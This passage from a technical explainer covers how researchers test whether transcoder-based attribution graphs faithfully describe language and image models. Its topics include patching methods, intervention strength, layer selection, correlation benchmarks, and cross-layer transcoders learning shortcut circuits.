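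Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit to the MLP output at layer 3. In the original model, the MLP at layer 3 may produce its unit only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. Removing the unit at layer 2 then also removes the one at layer 3, so if a researcher subtracts another unit at layer 3, that output becomes −1 instead of 0. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

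Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record the output y(ℓ) of each MLP. For every layer ℓ in the chosen range, they then compute a new output,

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

where d(ℓ) is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. They fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the MLPs after the range run as usual. In the example, both outputs fall by exactly 1, because the MLP at layer 3 has no chance to react to the change at layer 2.

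The drawback is that knock-on effects inside the range also disappear. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change switches off a feature at layer 3, the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 stay at their precomputed values. The range also can't extend to the end of the model, because every MLP output would then be fixed in advance and the experiment would show nothing about how the model responds.

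Iterative patching keeps the knock-on effects of changing a feature. After the change, the researcher recomputes the features that read from later layers in the range, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. However, the transcoder computes these effects, so within the range the test partly checks the transcoder against itself. Errors also build up because every step encodes and decodes the activations again. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

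Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. So two people who report "the effect of ablating this feature" may have run different experiments. Readers need to know which method was used, and over which layers.

### The first link comes almost free

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values during these experiments, as they do when they build the graph. They acknowledge that, as a result, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge.

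The reason is in the arithmetic. The intervention changes the residual stream by a known multiple of the source's decoder vectors, and, as in the graph itself, fixed attention carries that change linearly to the target's encoder vector. If the patched range runs right up to the layer where the target reads, the target's pre-activation has to change by

Δh_t = (M − 1) · A(s→t)

which is the edge weight again, multiplied by a number the researcher chose. In the invented example from earlier, the Dallas feature had an edge of 2.0 to the Texas feature. Ablating Dallas must lower the pre-activation of Texas by 2.0, and steering it at −1 must lower it by 4.0. Both the decoder vector and the encoder vector belong to the transcoder, and no MLP of the original model has had a chance to do anything. The result would be the same if the transcoder had learned features that the model doesn't use at all.

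Suppose the graph has a chain from features A to B to C to a token. Suppressing A automatically lowers B, so the test becomes informative only at C. Whether C falls depends on whether the original MLPs, which read the altered residual stream, now write less of what the transcoder attributes to B. If B is only an artifact of the transcoder, C may not change.

For this to work, the patched range has to end early enough for B's effects to reach the token. If the graph also has a direct edge from A to the token, that edge accounts for part of the fall in the token's score, and only the rest is evidence about the chain. Suppose the direct edge is 0.4 and the researcher steers A at −1. The direct edge then accounts for a fall of about 0.8. If the score falls by 3, the remaining 2.2 is evidence about the chain. If it falls by only 0.8, the direct edge explains the whole fall and the experiment hasn't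 confirmed the chain.

### The acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the final answer. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly on attention.

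The researchers steered each supernode at −1 and measured the total activation of the others. Suppressing a word suppressed the features for its letter, as expected, since effects along direct edges are nearly automatic. More usefully, the activation of "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". This fits the graph, where the two letters combine in that supernode.

The graph also predicts how an intervention's effect should depend on the layers it covers. In the graph, "Analytics" affects the answer mostly through groups at layer 13 and beyond. If a researcher suppresses an "Analytics" feature from layer 1 up to some end layer, and repeats the experiment with later and later end layers, the effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13. It should then shrink, because the patched range begins to cover the intermediate groups and block the indirect effects that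 pass through them. Few wrong graphs would predict the same curve, so this sweep is a stricter test than a single measurement. Ameisen and colleagues ran it for each "Analytics" feature, though with a large steering factor.

Suppressing the "say _A" group at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the probability of "DAG", but the effect was visible at −5. Ameisen and colleagues say the response was weak because the group contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and because "say _A" influences the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_".

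Both reasons are plausible and can be checked against the graph, since a group with weak outgoing edges should have weak effects. The researchers might have concluded that the group hardly matters if they had stopped at −1, or that it matters a lot if they had seen only the result at −5. Together, the results suggest that the group's effect is in the direction the graph shows, but that it contributes little to this particular answer.

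### What strong steering does to the evidence

Ameisen and colleagues report that, as with the acronym prompt, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output meaningfully, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. When they added a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often set its activation well above the usual level. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. In Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues multiplied "Texas" features by −4 and raised "California" features, found on another prompt, to ten times their original value.

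They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely. This is plausible because some of the information about "Texas" may sit in error nodes, in features outside the group, or in layers outside the patched range. A stronger intervention on the known features would then compensate for the missing part. But a strong enough intervention in almost any direction might also disrupt the answer, in which case the disruption would not be evidence for the graph.

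An experiment on image generators shows how real that danger is. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns text prompts into pictures by removing noise in several steps. They steered features at strengths from −15 to −80. One of their test cases was the model's habit of painting objects in their usual colour, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a "red" feature together with three companions, always at −80, and varied only how they picked the companions. A person who didn't know which method had produced which picture then judged the results:

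| How they picked the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |
| By co-activation with the "red" feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| By activation on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| By contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |

The features picked by contrast removed the red almost completely, but they did so mostly by destroying the object, which a measure of redness alone would miss. The graph's companions did much less damage, but their lead over co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. At this strength, a large effect on the output means very little without a comparison at the same strength (a later section covers random baselines) and a check for other damage.

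An intervention should also change only one thing at a time. In the same model, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that fires on "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone at −60 turned the dog into a cat in one image out of 36. Suppressing them at −20 while also steering the text feature at −30 did so in 36.1% of images. We would expect this if the negative edges are real. But the two conditions differ in strength as well as in features, and Mazur and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the text feature's effect.

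The best protection is to report results at a range of intervention strengths, starting from ablation. An effect that starts small, goes in the predicted direction and grows steadily is much more convincing than one that appears only at a strength of −80.

### What choosing the best layer does to the evidence

Researchers also adjust settings other than strength after seeing results. For each supernode in the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers and reported the layer range that suppressed the output most.

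There is a good reason to search for the end layer that gives the largest effect. Constrained patching blocks knock-on effects inside the patched range, so a range that ends too late hides a real effect, and one that ends too early leaves out much of what the feature writes. But the largest of many measurements overstates the typical one, and an irrelevant group of features would also look more important if someone searched for the layer where suppressing it did the most harm.

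The researchers picked the range by its effect on the output, so the size of the fall in "DAG" is unreliable. The response of the "say DA_" group is better evidence, because they didn't pick the range by its effect on that group.

Researchers can also fix the range of layers beforehand. Hanna and colleagues used layers 16 to 21 for the Texas features because that range was late enough for all of the features to have an effect, a reason someone could give before seeing any output. Researchers can also choose the range on one prompt and then use it on others. Where neither is practical, they should report the whole sweep and search for any comparison group's best layer in the same way.

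### When the model compensates

Sometimes a prediction fails because the graph is wrong, but it can also fail because the rest of the model compensates for the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues call this self-correction.

A graph's prediction can fail because of features that were off in the normal run. For example, a hypothetical backup feature with a threshold of 1 might receive +2 from the prompt and −1.5 from feature A. Its total is 0.5, so it stays off. When a researcher ablates A, the total rises to 2 and the backup feature fires. If it promotes the same answer as A did, the output hardly changes. The graph contains only features that were active in the normal run, so it can describe A's effect in that run correctly and still give the wrong prediction for ablating A.

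Attention heads can compensate as well. In the "Aunt Sally" experiments described earlier, Kamath and colleagues suspected that later heads took over when one stopped attending. An experiment with frozen attention can't detect this because no head can change where it attends. The experiment may therefore show a larger effect than the same ablation would have if attention weren't frozen.

Freezing attention during the intervention isolates the path that the graph describes, and leaving it free shows how much the model depends on that path, so neither version is the single correct one. Running both takes little compute, and a large gap between their results suggests that attention partly compensates for the intervention.

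Looking at intermediate layers as well as the output helps distinguish self-correction from a wrong graph. If B and C fall as predicted but the answer recovers later, the result supports the early part of the chain. The researcher can then look for features that were inactive in the normal run but active in the altered one. If C never falls, self-correction is a much less convincing explanation.

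### How often the predictions hold

A few successful case studies show that graphs can be right, but researchers choose which cases to study, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests in bulk.

For 20 prompts, researchers ablated each feature in the prompt's graph and measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence. A feature's influence on the output, which counts indirect paths as well as direct ones, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. So the indirect paths in a graph help predict the effect of ablating a feature.

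For each feature, they then recorded how much ablating it changed the activation of every downstream feature, relative to the downstream feature's normal value, and compared these changes with the influences in the graph. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no ablation effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

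A correlation of 0.72 means that one ranking accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. That is enough to help decide which paths to investigate, but not to trust any particular path. The figure probably also overstates how faithful the graphs are. Some of the pairs are connected by direct edges, which are almost certain to pass the test because attention is frozen. And because influence has no sign, the researchers compared only the sizes of effects. If the graph showed one feature exciting another, the prediction would count as a success even if the first feature inhibited the second.

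Their most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original 18-layer model. They froze attention in both, made the same change in each, and compared the resulting changes in activations at every later layer. Sometimes they changed an upstream feature, and sometimes they pushed the residual stream along a feature's encoder vector or in a random direction.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed the same way) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at that layer the stand-in may get the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

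After that, the errors compound from layer to layer. The direction gradually gets worse, and the size can end up far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. The original model rescales its vectors when they grow, whereas the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old values. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders on direction. Larger cross-layer transcoders give graphs with better replacement and completeness scores, but they did slightly worse than smaller ones.

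This is compatible with the successful case studies, which test much less. They usually change a whole group of features, check only whether others go up or down, and use the layer with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. In principle, a graph predicts every feature's effect on every other, and those predictions are reasonably good over a few layers and much worse over many.

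A sensible way to test a long chain is therefore to split it into overlapping pieces of two links each and test each piece. A test of a single link is too easy to pass, and the stand-in's predictions are too unreliable by the end of a long chain for a failure to mean much.

### The same test on image models

In June 2026, Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1 schnell. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream at each of 16 layers. Each of their graphs explains one feature at one stage of denoising.

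The researchers tested 86 graphs, 51 for image features and 35 for text features. In each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs. They ablated one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output at its own position. They then ran the original model with this change and measured how much the pre-activations of the other 29 features changed. They used the original model because the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition.

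They later trained transcoders for two more image generators and tested 80 graphs of image features on each. The table gives the average Spearman correlations, with the language-model result for comparison.

| Model | Graphs | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 51 image features | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 35 text features | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 80, image features | 0.62 |
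| SD3.5-medium | 80, image features | 0.58 |

A different team got similar results with a different kind of model and transcoder, which is encouraging. But among the image features of FLUX.1 schnell, the correlation for individual graphs ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good correlation for any particular graph.

In the text graphs, the strong connections are fairly trustworthy, but the order of the weaker ones is not. The graphs' Pearson correlation, which depends heavily on the few largest effects, was 0.74, close to the 0.77 for image graphs. Their Spearman correlation was much lower because it weights every pair equally. Among pairs with low or middling influence, two with the same predicted influence could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

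These results also support the earlier warning that a graph with few errors can still be unfaithful. Features accounted for 84% of what the graph was meant to explain in the pruned text graphs and 46% in the image graphs, but the text graphs ranked the effects of ablations less accurately.

Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that their 86 graphs came from their own case studies and aren't an independent sample. Their design also covers only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it can't detect a feature that matters in the model but has little influence in the graph.

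### The answer depends on the kind of ablation

Researchers learned before attribution graphs existed that small choices in an ablation can change how faithful a circuit appears. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied older circuits, whose parts are whole attention heads and MLPs. Researchers score such a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues listed six choices this requires, including whether to ablate a component's whole output or only one connection, what value to put in its place, and at which tokens. No two of the seven earlier papers they examined had made the same choices.

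Miller and colleagues' main example was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should end in "Mary". Its discoverers had found that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues changed the details of the ablation, they got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. Even with a fixed method, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

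They also showed why no method is always the right one. They used a tiny transformer that a compiler had produced from a program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The connection seems essential when it is set to zero, because that destroys the information, but irrelevant when its value is replaced with the one from another input, because that changes nothing. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

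Attribution graphs have the same ambiguity. The acronym graph includes features for being inside an acronym. Setting them to zero tests why the model writes an acronym at all, and the model might stop writing one. Replacing their values with those from another acronym prompt tests why the model writes "DAG" rather than another acronym, and the answer would probably stay "DAG".

A recent definition of faithfulness includes the choice of intervention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from Guide Labs, require two things of an explanation. The first is agreement, which means that the effect predicted from the explanation matches the observed effect within a set tolerance ξ:

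|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The other requirement is validity, which means the interventions are of a kind the model encountered in training. For changes to internal concepts, the new values must stay within the range the model normally produces.

Agreement in this sense is stricter than correlation. If a graph predicts falls of 1, 2 and 3 and the real falls are 10, 20 and 30, the Spearman correlation is 1, but every prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. Influence can't be used for this test because it has no units, so the researcher has to get the predicted numbers by making the same change in the local replacement model.

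Validity is harder to apply, because nobody trains ordinary language models to cope with ablated features. Madsen and colleagues build their own model to meet this condition, and they argue that methods applied after training can't guarantee it. Their rule would disqualify every experiment in this section, which seems too strict. The limit on values is more practical. Transcoder features are zero on most inputs and never negative, so setting one to zero keeps it in its normal range, unlike setting it to −1, −5 or −80. The result at −5 for "say _A" therefore shows what the model does when forced into an unnatural state. An ablation would better show what the group contributes to "DAG", even if the effect were too small to see.

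## Checking whether the stand-in computes in a different way from the model

An intervention can only test a step that appears in the graph. If the model computes its answer in two steps and the transcoder does it in one, the graph has no intermediate node to ablate, and interventions on the other nodes may all have the predicted effects. Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out this mismatch, because the training loss doesn't depend on how the transcoder reaches its output.

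Researchers have shown that this happens in networks small enough for them to know the true mechanism. It is harder to tell how often it happens in language models, but there are several ways to look for it.

### A feature for a single data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

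ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network easily finds the right solution, which has one feature for each ReLU.

Olah then repeated one data point in the transcoder's training data:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …]

When p made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

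p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, fires when the input resembles p and outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three positions shift so that they no longer fire on p. But the original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something the network hasn't.

A transcoder learns a datapoint feature of this kind only if the data point p recurs in its training data and training penalises active features. The penalty favours the datapoint feature because it is the only feature active on p, whereas the correct solution uses three. When Olah varied how often p recurred and how strong the penalty was, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

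Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and its output is exactly right. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original network returns 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three positions, but the datapoint feature returns 0.9 in all three. A graph for p would therefore show each of these outputs depending on all three inputs, although in the network each depends on only one.

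This problem is hard to spot in a language model because the model does memorise some passages, and a feature for one of those passages is correct. Licences and other boilerplate recur in most large collections of web text, so training can push a transcoder to learn features for them whether or not the model did. If all of a feature's strongest examples come from one passage, a useful check is to change a few words of the passage and see whether the model and the transcoder still respond alike.

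### Comparing derivatives

A layer's Jacobian is the table of its derivatives, which give the change in each output per unit of change in each input. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the features that are active on the input:

J(x) = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

where e_f and d_f are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature f. The Jacobian therefore depends on which weights are in use, but not on irrelevant details such as the order of the neurons. For the first three positions of p, the original network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

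Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Calculating it in full would take a lot of compute, but the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over random vectors v is proportional to it and takes much less. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three positions remained slightly inaccurate.

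A transcoder can artificially lower this penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but they change the Jacobian a lot. A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, we should expect the Jacobian to have one large component for the concept and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that copied the small components would be modelling a side effect. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

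The Jacobian can also be used to test a finished transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, which would be 0.58 for the first three positions in the example above. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Gemma Scope transcoder scored about 0.3. Almost all of this similarity came from features that copy single neurons, and the other features together scored only about 0.05. No transcoder with so few active features could score 1, but keeping only the model's most active neurons, in equal number, generally gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' in late layers.

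The same paper trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and they accounted for less than 14% of all feature activations. This doesn't prove that the unmatched features are wrong, since two different sets of features could describe the same computation. The result also comes from one layer and one training recipe, and more features recurred with another recipe. Still, if a graph's explanation depends on one feature, the explanation should still hold after the transcoder is retrained from a new random start.

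### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

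g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each true XOR makes one of the four first-layer neurons output 1. If both XORs are true, the four outputs add up to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1 and i is 0. The network has to take two steps, because the second layer computes the answer from e, f, g and h.

The researchers trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read the four intermediate values and fired only when the whole expression was true, as the real neuron does. The CLT's second-layer features never fired.

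Instead, eight of the CLT's first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four combinations of inputs that make the expression true. For example, one of these wrote e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second layer's when a and c were 1 and b and d were −1. The other four handled inputs for which an XOR is false.

A graph built from this CLT would have no error nodes, so its replacement score would be perfect. But the graph would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, with no path from the intermediate values. Ablating one of the four features with constrained patching would also seem to confirm this graph. The feature writes to both layers, so the patch would remove i directly, without testing whether i depends on e and g.

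### Why training favours the shortcut

On that input, a description that followed the network's steps would need three active features, one for each of the two XORs and one for the final AND, while the lookup table needs only one.

This advantage may persist in a language model, even though a table of every possible input would be impossibly large, because CLT training penalizes extra decoders little or not at all. If training only limits the number of active features, a feature that is already active can write to more layers with no added penalty. Other CLTs are trained with a penalty that grows with the feature's activation and the length of its decoder vector, which consists of the decoders for all layers joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N. With N separate features, one per layer, the lengths would add up to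 N. For nine layers, the totals are 3 for the single feature and 9 for the separate features.

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the decoders separately, so that both options would have a penalty of N. They hadn't tried it, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another approach is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute and the longest skips would be impossible, although a feature could still skip a step within its range.

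### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues then looked for the same bias in real language models. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer.

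For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing transcoders and built graphs for several dozen prompts, including memorised texts and ordinary sentences from the web. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. In the PLT graphs, the contribution built up roughly evenly across the layers.

These patterns fit the theory, but a perfectly faithful CLT could produce them too. If a concept becomes active early in a model and stays active for ten layers, a CLT can represent it with one early feature, whereas PLTs need a copy at each layer. A concentration in early layers is therefore a reason to look for skipped steps, but it doesn't show that the CLT skips any.

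*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary finding that, in two open CLTs, features that wrote more of their output to later layers tended to resemble the nearest neuron less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper takes this as a hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that correctly summarises the work of several layers would probably not resemble a single neuron either.

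### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The most concrete example uses the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell". It could be reciting the text from memory alone, or it could also be using its general knowledge of English.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Some direct connections from words in the licence might represent memorisation. Lange and colleagues interpret the graph as showing general grammar with a small memorised correction.

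The CLT graph also has features that promote forms of "sell" and a feature for the commas in this list. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular words or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. This graph suggests that the model simply memorised the licence.

Lange and colleagues found that the verb features fired where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, similar steering shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

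This is good evidence that the PLT found a direction that controls the form of verbs in the original model, and that the CLT missed it. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this direction for the licence, because a model could have a general mechanism for verb forms and not need it for a text it has memorized. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT may be right here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLT. One reader objected that the example might show only that this particular CLT missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that they expect CLTs to miss features in the middle layers.

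If CLTs tend to skip steps, their graphs are better evidence for an intermediate step than against one. In the Dallas graph, the Texas features appeared even though training encourages a CLT to leave them out. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT's graph might show a direct route where the model takes two steps.

### The case for cross-layer transcoders

CLTs have this freedom because several consecutive layers may add to the same concept, working together like one large MLP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that every per-layer transcoder may then have to learn the concept again. The resulting graph contains a long chain of near-copies, and each link can introduce an error. CLTs merge these copies, which gives them the shorter paths and higher replacement scores described earlier.

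But this doesn't settle which graph is more faithful. In the perturbation tests described earlier, PLTs predicted the direction of the model's response about as well as CLTs did. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds also behaved very similarly when they replaced MLPs in an image classifier. It preferred CLTs because only they show explicitly what each layer contributes to later ones, but the CLT got those contributions wrong in the XOR network.

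A concept the model carries from layer 0 to layer 10 can look just like a shortcut past layers 1 to 9. Lange and colleagues suspect that a CLT of the current design can't merge a carried concept across layers without risking such a shortcut.

### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

When Lange and colleagues first published their results online, a reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differed from the network's. An input of 0.5, for example, would be outside the 16 cases in the training data. This reader took faithfulness to be about correct behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

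Lange agreed that the test would be useful but thought faithfulness required more. Two programs might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, yet an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs.

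The disagreement shrinks if the stand-in is also judged on how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Someone could tell the two multiplication programs apart by changing a partial sum halfway through a calculation. Anyone who wants to edit a model, or find out whether it really works through a problem, needs those predictions to be right, though someone who only wants to know what the model will write next may not.

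### Checks for a particular graph

The easiest check is to count the active features in each layer and compare a CLT with PLTs for the same model. If the CLT has no active features in a layer whose neurons clearly affect the answer, it is missing part of the model's computation. A milder imbalance can occur even when the CLT is faithful, as we saw. The check doesn't work for CLTs trained to have the same number of active features in every layer, because they pass regardless of what they have learned.

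A more direct test is to stop the second layer from receiving the first layer's output. In the XOR network, a researcher could remove e, f, g and h from the second layer's input and leave everything else unchanged. The real neuron would then compute ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so i would be 0 even when the expression is true. The CLT graph predicts that i stays at 1, because no second-layer feature contributes to it.

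For a language model, the equivalent is to subtract the suspected intermediate concept from what the later MLPs read, while leaving it in the residual stream. If the answer stays the same, the layers were probably contributing in parallel; if it changes, a later layer probably needed the earlier one's result. However, a later layer might read a concept only to strengthen it, so it helps to compare what the two layers write. If the later layer writes in a very different direction, it has probably computed something new.

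Unusual inputs can reveal memorisation by the transcoder. For the licence, a researcher might replace the verbs with ones that never appear in licences, then compare the original model with the full replacement model on the new text. A new local replacement model would be unsuitable because its new error nodes would hide any failure. A mismatch shows that the transcoder has gone wrong somewhere, but a match is less informative because the transcoder may handle the new text with different features. Lange and colleagues raised the idea of such tests for real language models but hadn't run them.

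The remaining check is to rebuild the graph from different units. If a CLT graph shows a direct route and a PLT graph shows an intermediate step, the hand-over test can help decide between them. If the two graphs agree, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because both kinds of transcoder are trained to be sparse and could learn the same datapoint feature. A graph built from the model's own neurons doesn't have this problem.

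### Graphs made of neurons

Until recently, neuron graphs seemed too large to be practical. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, earlier work on the small model Pythia-70M found that about 100 sparse-autoencoder features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Much of the gap arose because that work measured the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the neurons inside the MLP instead.

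Their method needs no trained stand-in. It treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a multiplier that is fixed for a given prompt, and computes all the attributions to the output in a single backward pass. It has no reconstruction errors, so its graphs have no error nodes. But it also freezes attention, which has the same drawback as in a transcoder graph. The edge weights also change from prompt to prompt, because the multipliers do.

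Arora and colleagues used it to trace the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in the original graph, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, steering one "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

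So the step through Texas appears in a different model and without a transcoder. This makes it less likely that the step is an artifact of CLTs in general, although it can't confirm the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job.

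In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen MLPs increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this figure leaves out a shared MLP that processes every token. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

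Those totals are for predicting text in general, and one answer may depend on far fewer neurons, as in the Dallas circuit. Still, the totals suggest that neuron graphs could get harder to read as models grow.

Researchers also disagree about what a single neuron means. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. The same neuron can still have different functions on different prompts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

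Transcoders do better than neurons on some specific concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with 0% for neurons.

A transcoder feature with no matching neuron may also correspond to a small group of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fire in layer 22, but none is specific to the colour. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One transcoder had features that fired most strongly on "red" alone. A combination of four neurons reproduced the decoder of one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest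 single neuron. The paper leaves open whether the model itself uses such combined concepts. A researcher could test this for a particular graph by ablating the feature and the group of neurons separately and checking whether the later steps change in the same way.

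## Comparing the graph with circuits that are already known

Another way to test attribution graphs is to build one for a behaviour whose circuit researchers have already identified by other means, and check whether the graph shows the same circuit. If it doesn't, researchers have reason to doubt graphs of behaviours nobody has explained. A match is some reassurance, but how much depends on how reliable the earlier finding is and how closely the known behaviour resembles the new one.

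### What counts as a known circuit

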